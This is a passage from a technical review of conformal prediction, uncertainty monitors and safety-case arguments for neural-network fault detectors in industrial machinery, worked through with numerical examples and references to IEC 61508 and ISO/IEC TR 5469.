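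The 1% is also an average over operating conditions. If 10% of healthy windows come from heavy loads, the false-alarm rate could be 9.1% at heavy loads and 0.1% at all others. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) reports a large difference of this kind, although its alarms are not conformal. Overall, 17.5% of healthy operating points raised an alarm, but the rate was only 4.1% among points that resembled the training data in speed and torque. Those made up 63.1% of the points, which implies a rate of about 40% among the rest.

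Neighbouring windows create another problem because they are not exchangeable with windows from a different day. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) deals with this by computing one score for each complete run of a two-armed robot, since runs can be exchangeable even if the time steps within them are not. A 1% target then needs at least 99 healthy runs, and the guarantee limits false alarms per run instead of per window. According to the paper, the guarantee does not strictly hold in use because of wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment.

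If engineers use correlated windows for calibration, the loss of coverage depends on how long the correlation lasts. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a bound on this loss that scales with √(*t*/*n*), where *t* is the number of time steps the dependence lasts and *n* is the number of calibration windows, but it reports observed losses closer to *t*/*n*. Ignoring constants, with *t* = 100 and *n* = 10,000, √(*t*/*n*) gives a loss of 10 percentage points and *t*/*n* gives 1. Even a one-point loss would double a 1% false-alarm rate. The realised coverage also no longer follows the Beta distribution. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) shows that dependence changes how much the realised coverage varies, and that very strong dependence can make its distribution non-normal.

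The "healthy" recordings may also contain faults that nobody noticed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that this usually makes the detector raise too few alarms. Suppose ten of the 999 calibration windows came from a cracked bearing and have the ten highest scores. A new fault with a slightly lower score then has a p-value of at least 0.011 and raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate also falls, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

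### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A limit on the false-alarm rate does not limit the share of alarms that are false, which can be close to 100% when faults are rare. *Beyond Validity* (2026) treats this as a problem of testing many windows at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure addresses it for a batch of *m* windows by finding the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *kα*/*m*, then flagging the *k* windows with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected share of false flags at or below *α* if the healthy windows are independent of one another, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

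This needs much more calibration data. For example, a batch might have 100,000 windows, 100 of them faulty, with a target of at most 10% of flags being false. With 999 calibration windows, the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 windows in the batch score higher than every calibration window. On average, only about 100 healthy windows do, and the faulty ones add at most 100 more. Flagging just 100 windows requires p-values of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration windows.

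### Limiting missed faults

Because the detector was calibrated only on healthy windows, the theorem gives no limit on missed faults. Engineers can get one by calibrating on faults instead. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does this for cameras, using held-out examples of the event the alarm should detect.

To limit the miss rate to 1 in 1,000, a plant would need records of at least 999 separate faults and would set the threshold at the lowest score among them. This limit again holds on average over calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the threshold from one particular set meets the limit, the plant would need 2,995 faults, the same number as in a test without failures. The limit applies only if future faults are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so it does not cover new fault types. It also does not restrict the number of false alarms.

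### Sets of possible faults

Conformal prediction can also return a set of labels instead of an alarm. This requires labelled calibration windows that include faults. A common score is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct label. For a new window, the software computes this score for every possible label, converts each score into a p-value, and keeps the labels with a p-value above *α*. If the target is 1% and the 990th smallest of 999 calibration scores is 0.95, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 5%. A window with probabilities of 84% for "healthy", 11% for an inner-ring crack and 4% for an outer-ring crack therefore gets the set {healthy, inner-ring crack}.

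Under exchangeability, the prediction set contains the correct label at least 99% of the time on average. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a study of the electrical circuits that detect trains on a railway, argues that naming two likely failure types with 99% confidence is more useful to maintenance planners than giving one doubtful answer. This seems right for early faults, because their signals resemble one another.

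The study also treats a set with one label as a highly confident answer, but the 99% guarantee does not apply to those sets separately. Out of 10,000 sets, 100 may leave out the correct label. If 1,000 sets have a single label, all 100 errors could be among them, and 10% of the apparently confident answers would be wrong. A fault type missing from the list of labels can't appear in any set.

Label p-values can also serve as sample-level scores. In *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (2021), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues predicted whether simulated systems could reach an unsafe state. They used the highest p-value ("credibility") and one minus the second-highest ("confidence") to decide which predictions to reject. The conformal version caught every wrong prediction in five of six case studies. However, the rejection rule was a classifier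 trained on validation data, so the conformal theorem does not guarantee how many errors it catches.

### Why no method can cover every window

An operator would prefer a guarantee for the specific window of sensor data on the screen, but no useful method can provide one without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees 99% coverage for every possible input, whatever the distribution of the data, then for continuous sensor readings it must include each label in its prediction set with a probability of at least 99%, which would make the sets almost useless.

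The proof compares two plants whose data are nearly indistinguishable. For any window *x* and any label, such as "ball fault", the second plant is identical to the first except that one sample in a million is exactly *x* with a ball fault. A set of 999 recordings would contain such a sample less than 0.1% of the time, so the method almost always receives the same data in both plants. In the second plant, *x* always means a ball fault, so the method has to include that label. It must then include it almost as often in the first plant, and the difference shrinks to zero as the added sample is made rarer. The same argument works for every label.

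In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider a weaker form of conditional coverage, which requires 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. An ordinary conformal method achieves this if it aims for 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. The paper's authors prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do substantially better than this inefficient approach.

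### Guarantees for chosen groups

Engineers can get useful guarantees by dividing the calibration windows into groups chosen in advance, by load or speed, and computing a separate threshold for each group. The 1% limit then applies within each group, but each group needs at least 99 calibration windows. Ten loads at ten speeds make 100 groups, which would need at least 9,900 windows.

The groups can also be fault types, which gives a separate coverage guarantee for each type. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a label with fewer than about 1/*α* examples will be in every prediction set. With 50 recorded ball faults and a 1% target error rate, for example, every set would include "ball fault".

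In the earlier example of a detector that missed every ball fault, prediction sets containing only the detector's answer would have 99% coverage overall and 0% for ball faults. Calibrating each class separately would add "ball fault" to the sets for damaged balls, but also to most sets for healthy bearings, because the network cannot distinguish the two. The larger sets correctly represent what the network can tell apart, but they do not help the operator find the damaged balls.

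### A conformal fault detector tested on another machine

*Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2025) claims that its method controls the false-alarm rate and handles distribution shifts well. Five networks were trained to recognise healthy bearings and three fault types, using either the Case Western recordings or a set from Southeast University in China, and each was then tested on the other set. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, where guessing would give 25%, but the prediction sets still reached their target coverage.

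This result is less surprising because Mei and colleagues calibrated on half of the labelled data from the new machine and tested on the other half. The shift therefore lay between training and calibration, and the theorem still holds as long as there is no shift between calibration and testing. A plant would need labelled faults from the new machine to do the same. *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025), which concerns the motors that move railway switches, also calibrates on half of its test set. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, the space launcher study, warns that conformal prediction may become less accurate when test data differ from calibration data.

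The sets were also large, averaging between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels at a 10% risk level. Including each label at random with a probability of 90% would also give 90% coverage, with an average of 3.6 labels. Three of the ten combinations of network and data set averaged more than that.

The claim about false alarms does not follow from coverage. The method returns "faulty" whenever the set contains any fault label, so a healthy window with the set {healthy, ball fault} raises a false alarm even though the set covers the correct label. For the network whose sets average 3.84 labels, at most about 5% of the sets can have fewer than two labels, and every set with two or more includes a fault label. If a quarter of the windows were healthy, the system would have called at least 79% of them faulty. Mei and colleagues report coverage and set size but no false-alarm rates.

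An alarm that sounds only when "healthy" is missing from the set would avoid this mistake. Even then, the 10% limit would apply only to the average error rate over all labels. If a quarter of the windows were healthy and all the errors fell on them, 40% of healthy windows would raise a false alarm. Calibrating the "healthy" label on healthy windows alone applies the 10% limit to those windows, and the method then becomes the simple rank test.

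### A threshold tested on later recordings

A fairer test sets the threshold on earlier data and measures false alarms on later data. Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, did this for a particle detector at CERN. The task was to find blocks of data, each about one minute long, in which part of the detector had malfunctioned. Wang added eight types of artificial defect to real recordings, used earlier runs to set a conformal threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, and tested it on later runs. Wang treated exchangeability between the runs as an assumption to check.

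The false-alarm rate on later runs was 1.0%, the target rate. The choice of score probably explains much of this result. Recordings differed far more between runs than within a run, so Wang compared each block with the rest of its own run. The residuals then had nearly the same distribution in every run. A plant could similarly compare a machine with its own recent behaviour, but a fault that lasted for the whole comparison period might be missed because the reference data would contain it too.

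Even though its false-alarm rate met the target, the detector found only 43% of the blocks with defects. For defect types left out of training, it found 18%. Training on a wider range of synthetic failures raised this to 34% but lowered detection of the known types by three percentage points.

### Reweighting the calibration data

When no stable score is available, engineers can change the calibration instead. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz et al., 2025) describes three main approaches: reweighting the calibration data, updating it with recent errors, and adjusting the target as results come in. Updating requires someone to know that the recent data are healthy. Otherwise, a developing fault gradually becomes part of the calibration data.

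Reweighting gives each healthy calibration window *x*ᵢ the same kind of weight *w*(*x*ᵢ) as in the estimate of accuracy without labels, *p*_new(*x*ᵢ)/*p*_old(*x*ᵢ). The p-value becomes

*p* = [*w*(*x*) + sum of *w*(*x*ᵢ) over calibration scores ≥ *s*] / [*w*(*x*) + sum of all *w*(*x*ᵢ)].

Suppose heavy loads account for 99 of 999 calibration windows but 80% of healthy windows in the new plant. Each heavy-load window then has a weight of about 8, and the lowest possible p-value at heavy load rises from 0.001 to 0.008. If only ten calibration windows came from heavy loads, the lowest p-value would be about 0.07. A detector with a 1% false-alarm limit would then stay within that limit but miss every fault at heavy load, because it could never raise an alarm there.

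The method is exact only if the weights are exact, and *Predictive inference for time series* notes that exact weights are rarely available. Software can estimate the weights from live data, but if those data include faults, the estimate may give more weight to windows that look faulty and so hide the faults. Weighting by load alone avoids this problem, but it assumes that healthy windows at a given load look the same in both plants.

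### Adjusting the threshold online

Another approach needs no weights and no labels. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) recommends online adaptation for industrial monitoring because it reduces false alarms after a shift. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, examines what such adaptation costs. The rule updates the threshold *q* after every window:

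new *q* = *q* + *η*(*e* − *α*),

where *e* is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, and *η* controls the speed of adjustment. With *η* = 0.05 and *α* = 1%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each quiet window lowers it by 0.0005. As long as the threshold stays within a bounded range, the long-run alarm rate must approach 1%, whatever the data look like.

This includes data from a faulty machine. If a fault suddenly raises every score by 2, it causes about 2/0.05 = 40 extra alarms. By then the threshold has caught up, and the alarm rate returns to 1% although the fault is still there. If a fault instead raises the scores by 0.0001 per window, the alarm rate settles at 1.2%. At one window a second, the scores rise by 8.6 in a day, but the operator gets only about 1,040 alarms instead of the usual 864. An alarm rate on target is therefore no evidence that the machine is healthy. Atarmla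 likewise writes that the guarantee does not certify that anything was watched.

The exact numbers apply only to this update rule, but a related limit applies to every detector. Suppose a detector must keep its false-alarm rate at or below 1% under any harmless drift of up to *v* per window. If the healthy signal drifts down by *v* per window while a fault pushes it up by 2*v* per window, the readings are identical to those from a harmless upward drift of *v*. No method can tell these cases apart, so the detector has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm for this fault, however large the fault eventually becomes.

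### Thresholds that allow for a limited shift

Distributionally robust fault detection accepts in advance that healthy data may change, but limits by how much. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses this approach because disturbances may not follow a bell curve. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information*, require that

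P(alarm) ≤ *α* for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance *θ* of the recorded healthy residuals.

The distance is an average shift per residual. Unlike the guarantee from conformal prediction, this limit covers new data from a different distribution, but it requires choosing the radius *θ*.

A single residual shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a plant has 1,000 healthy residuals, the ten largest average 3 degrees, and the target is 1%. In the worst case, the entire shift affects those ten, because they are closest to the alarm. If all ten lie below the threshold, it must be at least

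3 + *θ*/0.01 degrees.

A radius of 0.01 degrees gives a threshold of 4 degrees. If a sensor develops a constant offset of 0.5 degrees, every residual moves by 0.5 degrees, so the radius has to be 0.5 degrees and the threshold becomes 53 degrees. Raising the threshold by 0.5 degrees would have been enough for this shift, but the robust threshold also has to cover much less likely shifts. It is therefore better suited to small departures from the recorded data than to a new machine or load.

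Feng and colleagues also include a limit on missed detections for a critical fault whose effect on the signals is known in advance. The detection rate must be at least

*β* − *d*/*η*,

where *d* is the distance between the actual and recorded distributions and *η* is now a tolerance for such changes. With *β* = 95%, *η* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.01, the detector must catch the fault at least 90% of the time. In tests on three simulated tanks and a real battery cell, they found a substantial conflict between detecting the known fault and remaining sensitive to unknown ones. Their design also assumes a linear system in which faults add to the signals, so its guarantees do not carry over directly to a neural network.

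## What each measure can support in a safety case

Before relying on a detector to protect people, engineers need to know how often it misses a fault and what happens when it does, and a proven limit on false alarms establishes neither. They bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the first part of the general standard IEC 61508, describes a safety case as "clear, comprehensive and defensible arguments, supported by evidence" that a system meets the standard in its intended environment.

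### From a claim to its evidence

Suppose a neural-network detector has to stop a pump before a failing bearing starts a fire. The main claim might be that the protection fails for no more than one bearing fault in 500. The argument divides this into smaller claims: the detector finds most faults, a monitor flags most of those it misses, and an operator or a shutdown system responds to each flag in time. The evidence includes tests of these smaller claims and records showing that the plant's pumps, loads and sensors match those in the tests.

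A test can support a claim that a requirement is met only if the requirement is measurable. Sicking and colleagues recommend turning requirements into acceptance criteria before choosing an uncertainty method. In one of their examples, medical software should not mark out the regions of a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. This could mean that 99.5% of the scans it marks are marked correctly, which a test on representative scans can support. It could also mean that each marked scan has a 99.5% chance of being marked correctly, which good average calibration does not establish.

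ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems (reprinted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), allows engineers to use limits on estimated uncertainty as acceptance criteria, but only within an overall argument that also satisfies general risk criteria, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. An entropy limit of 0.06 nats, for example, does little to support a safety case until tests connect it to an error rate.

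### Where the monitor and the fallback sit

When an uncertainty monitor flags one of the detector's answers, a fallback takes over. The fallback can be an operator, a conventional alarm or an automatic shutdown. TR 5469 describes fallbacks built without AI, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power. The monitor may itself use AI, but then engineers have to justify how independent it is of the detector. An entropy score calculated from the detector's own outputs has very little independence.

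*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers instead of unfamiliar inputs. It still recommends testing the monitor against every kind of threat that the safety analysis identifies, since a monitor may detect some kinds much better than others.

The cause of a flag also affects which fallback will work. If a sensor has failed, a backup sensor may restore a reliable answer. If the fault type is new, the network has no correct label to give, so Ferreira and colleagues advise against a recovery that depends on a better prediction. Stopping the pump works in both cases if there is still time to stop it safely.

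A conventional alarm, such as a temperature limit on a bearing, is an attractive fallback because engineers can check its logic. But it may act too late, as the trackside detectors did at East Palestine. People are a flexible fallback but can make matters worse. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who, unaware of black ice on the road, takes over from an automated car because its caution seems unnecessary. A pump operator could similarly dismiss a correct flag because the pump sounds normal.

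### Dangerous failures per demand

Safety engineers call each occasion on which protection has to act a demand. For the pump, a demand is a bearing fault, which may last for thousands of windows. Let *m* be the share of faults that the detector misses and *u* the share of those misses that the monitor fails to flag. If the fallback always works, then

dangerous failures per demand = *m* × *u*.

The table shows how the result changes if engineers measure both rates on familiar data and conditions then shift.

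| | Familiar data | Only the monitor gets worse | Both get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed (*m*) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Misses not flagged (*u*) | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Dangerous failures per demand | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Roughly one failure in | 500 faults | 83 faults | 17 faults |

The last column is the most realistic of the three for a serious shift, because the unfamiliar data that cause more misses can also make the monitor less reliable. In that column, the failure rate is 30 times the rate on familiar data.

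IEC 61508 grades protection by safety integrity level (SIL). For protection that acts only rarely, SIL 1 corresponds to a failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and SIL 2 to a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. On familiar data, the monitor appears to move the pump's protection from SIL 1 to SIL 2. After either shift, the failure rate returns to the SIL 1 range.

A calculated rate is not enough to claim a SIL. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* explains that the standard also requires a minimum level of redundancy, because optimistic failure rates can make a design look safer than it is. The same caution applies to an optimistic value of *u*.

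The fallback can fail too. If it fails after a share *f* of flags, the formula becomes

dangerous failures per demand = *m* × [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *f*].

If the operator mishandles one flag in ten, the result for familiar data rises from 0.2% to 0.38%. Frequent false flags could raise *f* further, so a more sensitive monitor does not always make the plant safer. The formula also assumes that flags never cancel an alarm, but in a residual-based detector with a veto, a flag can do this and turn a detected fault into a missed one.

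The commutator inspection by Dong and colleagues gives real values for both factors. The network missed 19 of 110 defects, and the heatmap check left nine of those unflagged, or 8.2% of all defects. The 95% confidence threshold left 17 unflagged, or 15.5%. The heatmap check roughly halved the dangerous failures, but far more remained than would be acceptable for a typical safety function.

### Why the two rates are not independent

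The first formula is exact only if *u* is the rate for the faults the detector misses, under the same conditions as *m*. Engineers can get the wrong result if they average each rate over all faults and then multiply the averages.

| | Familiar faults | Unfamiliar faults | Average over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all faults | 95% | 5% | |
| Faults missed | 1% | 60% | 3.95% |
| Misses not flagged | 10% | 70% | 13% |
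| Dangerous failures per demand | 0.1% | 42% | 2.2% |

Multiplying the two averages, 3.95% and 13%, gives 0.5%, less than a quarter of the true rate of 2.2%. The product is too low because most misses come from unfamiliar faults, which the monitor also handles worst. Multiplying the 3.95% miss rate by 56%, the share of misses that go unflagged, gives the correct 2.2%.

A shared cause also sets a minimum failure rate. If 30% of misses come from a gap in the training data that also keeps the uncertainty score low, *u* cannot fall below 30%, even if the monitor catches all the others. With a 2% miss rate, at least 0.6% of demands end in a dangerous failure. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different training data, sensors, labelling rules or development teams. An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights has little of this diversity.

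Splitting the main claim into a miss rate and the share of misses that go unflagged does not reduce the testing needed either. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of misses go unflagged requires 29 independent misses, all flagged. At a 2% miss rate, collecting 29 misses takes about 1,450 faults. Testing the detector and monitor together for a failure rate below 0.2% takes nearly the same number, 1,497 faults with no unflagged misses.

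TR 5469 suggests including more rare events with serious consequences in the data than would occur naturally. This gives engineers more evidence about unfamiliar faults, but they have to weight the results by real frequencies before they calculate failures per demand. To do that, they need to know how common the unfamiliar faults are, which is often the least certain number in the calculation.

### What IEC 61508 allows

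IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones, which result from mistakes in specification or design. A network's misses are mostly systematic, because an ordinary network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same window. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot generally be quantified. Instead, it lets engineers claim a target failure rate if they meet all the standard's requirements, many of which concern how they developed the system. For a single system that acts on demand, the strictest target is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. To support that target by testing alone, engineers would have to test the system on about 300,000 faults without a failure.

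The development rules are hard to apply to neural networks. Lundteigen points out that training data specify a network's behaviour only implicitly, and that engineers cannot review a trained network as they would ordinary code. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 therefore does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives a milder reading, in which the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen's own definition of "not recommended" allows a justified exception. The standard's entry is also titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may not cover every use. The milder reading seems closer to the text, but Lundteigen's technical objections apply to fault detectors under either reading.

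The 2010 edition is still the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third edition in early 2027, and IEC had the final text of its second part by May 2026. The draft of the first part refers to three classes of AI technology, which TR 5469 defines as follows:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary reduction in risk.
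- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

According to TR 5469, deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III. The IEC draft covers class I directly, and class II in combination with a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of that specification as setting requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional functions that keep an AI system safe. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

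The safety case also depends on how the plant uses the detector. TR 5469 has a separate usage level for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. This level includes AI that further reduces risk and whose failure is not critical. A detector that advises maintenance staff while an independent temperature switch protects the pump could fit here. If the detector alone decides whether to stop the pump, it belongs to the most demanding level. The advisory design is much easier to defend because the main claim then depends on the switch.

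### Uncertainty, operating limits and later evidence

TR 5469 accepts Bayesian neural networks, dropout, ensembles and softmax outputs as possible sources of uncertainty measures. It also warns that confidence needs careful calibration and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. It allows a statistical confidence limit on the error rate, with the key assumption that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in use. Using an uncertainty score still requires that assumption, because engineers have to test the score on data too.

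Operating limits make the assumption easier to check. For the pump, the safety case might restrict the detector to certain loads, speeds and sensor types, and require the fallback outside them. These limits can still admit unfamiliar inputs, because load and speed may each be within range while their combination never occurred in training. TR 5469 cautions that simple input limits are unlikely to reveal such gaps when there are many inputs. A distance score may catch some of these unfamiliar inputs, so it makes sense to use it alongside the limits.

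Operating experience can supply further evidence. TR 5469 recommends using incident statistics to check safety performance and planning for model changes. The amount of experience needed can be very large. For hardware, Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 devices about 3.4 years. Lundteigen also notes that a software or hardware upgrade can make earlier field data invalid. Retraining a network raises the same problem, since the new version may miss faults that the old one found.

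The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act graded applications by how critical they were and asked for technical documentation of how the critical ones worked. Sicking and colleagues designed their framework partly to produce this kind of evidence for uncertainty estimators. However, documenting that a method is appropriate does not prove that its scores follow errors. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, still described the verification of machine learning in safety-critical applications as an open question.

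### A Bayesian network for system risk

A safety case usually exists on paper before a machine starts, but some researchers want to update the risk estimate during operation. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* proposes feeding SafeML alerts into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and is unrelated to the Bayesian neural networks that detect faults. The probability of any combination of values is

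P(*V*₁, …, *V*ₙ) = P(*V*₁ | its parents) × … × P(*V*ₙ | its parents),

where a variable's parents are the variables that directly influence it. When evidence arrives, such as a SafeML alert, software uses these probabilities to recalculate the rest.

The demonstration simulated a line of vehicles that followed a human-driven leader and used a neural network to recognise speed-limit signs. The Bayesian network combined the recognised sign and the SafeML result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It gave a probability for each of six system states. The table compares two cases in which the vehicle appears to be within the speed limit.

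| System state | No SafeML alert | SafeML alert |
|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 42.5% | 2.4% |
| Safe with uncertainty | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Warning | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Elevated risk | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| High risk | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| Critical machine-learning failure | 4.1% | 54.1% |

The alert alone makes the critical state the most likely, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of cruise control. This improves on a system that treats every recognised sign as correct. For a pump, a similar network could combine a detector's output with a distance alert, a temperature reading and the maintenance history.

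However, the 54.1% depends on the conditional probabilities in the network and is not a measured failure rate. The experiments consist of example cases, with no overall detection rates. In one example, SafeML raised a false alert when the neural network had recognised the sign correctly, and the probability of critical failure was still 54.1%. According to the paper, the switch is harmless in such cases, but SafeML also sometimes misses errors.

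A safety case for a particular machine can use a probability from the network only if it is based on error and flag rates measured on that machine. Suppose one "healthy" answer in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The probability that a flagged answer is wrong is then only 4.3%, far below 54%, though it may still be high enough to justify stopping the pump.

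### Matching measures to claims

Each row of the table gives the strongest claim a measure can reasonably support if engineers have tested it properly. Measures for a single window mostly support decisions about what to do next, while claims about failure rates need tests on many independent faults.

| Measure | Claim it can support | Assumption needed | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
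| Miss rate on test faults | "The detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of these kinds" | At least 2,995 independent faults without a miss, and future faults like them | "It will find new fault types" |
| Calibration error | "About 99% of answers with 99% confidence are correct" | The same mix of faults and conditions as in the test | "This answer has a 99% chance of being correct" |
| AUROC of an uncertainty score | "Wrong answers usually score higher than correct ones" | Errors in use resemble those in the test | "Few errors will pass the threshold" |
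| Softmax confidence or entropy | "An engineer should check this window before others" | The score ranks errors well in these conditions | "A low score means the answer is correct" |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | "The training data leave more than one plausible answer here" | The networks are varied enough to reveal this | "Networks that agree are right" |
| Distance from the training data | "This window is unlike the training windows" | The features preserve the relevant differences | "The answer is wrong", or "a nearby window is safe" |
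| Propagated sensor uncertainty | "The sensor's stated error is unlikely to change this answer" | The stated accuracy is right and the formula handles related errors | "The network has learned this fault correctly" |
| SafeML distance for a batch | "Recent data differ from the training data" | A suitable batch size and threshold | "The detector's error rate has risen" |
| Conformal alarm | "On average, at most 1% of healthy windows raise an alarm" | New healthy windows are exchangeable with the calibration windows | "The detector misses few faults" |
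| Conformal set of labels | "On average, 99% of sets contain the correct label" | New labelled windows are exchangeable with the calibration windows | "This particular set contains the correct label" |
| Share of withheld faults flagged | "The monitor recognises most faults of the kinds withheld" | The withheld faults represent those that will occur | "The monitor will notice any change in conditions" |
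| Miss rate times share of misses not flagged | "The protection fails for no more than one fault in 500" | Both rates come from the conditions of use, and the fallback works | "The failure rate will stay the same after a shift" |
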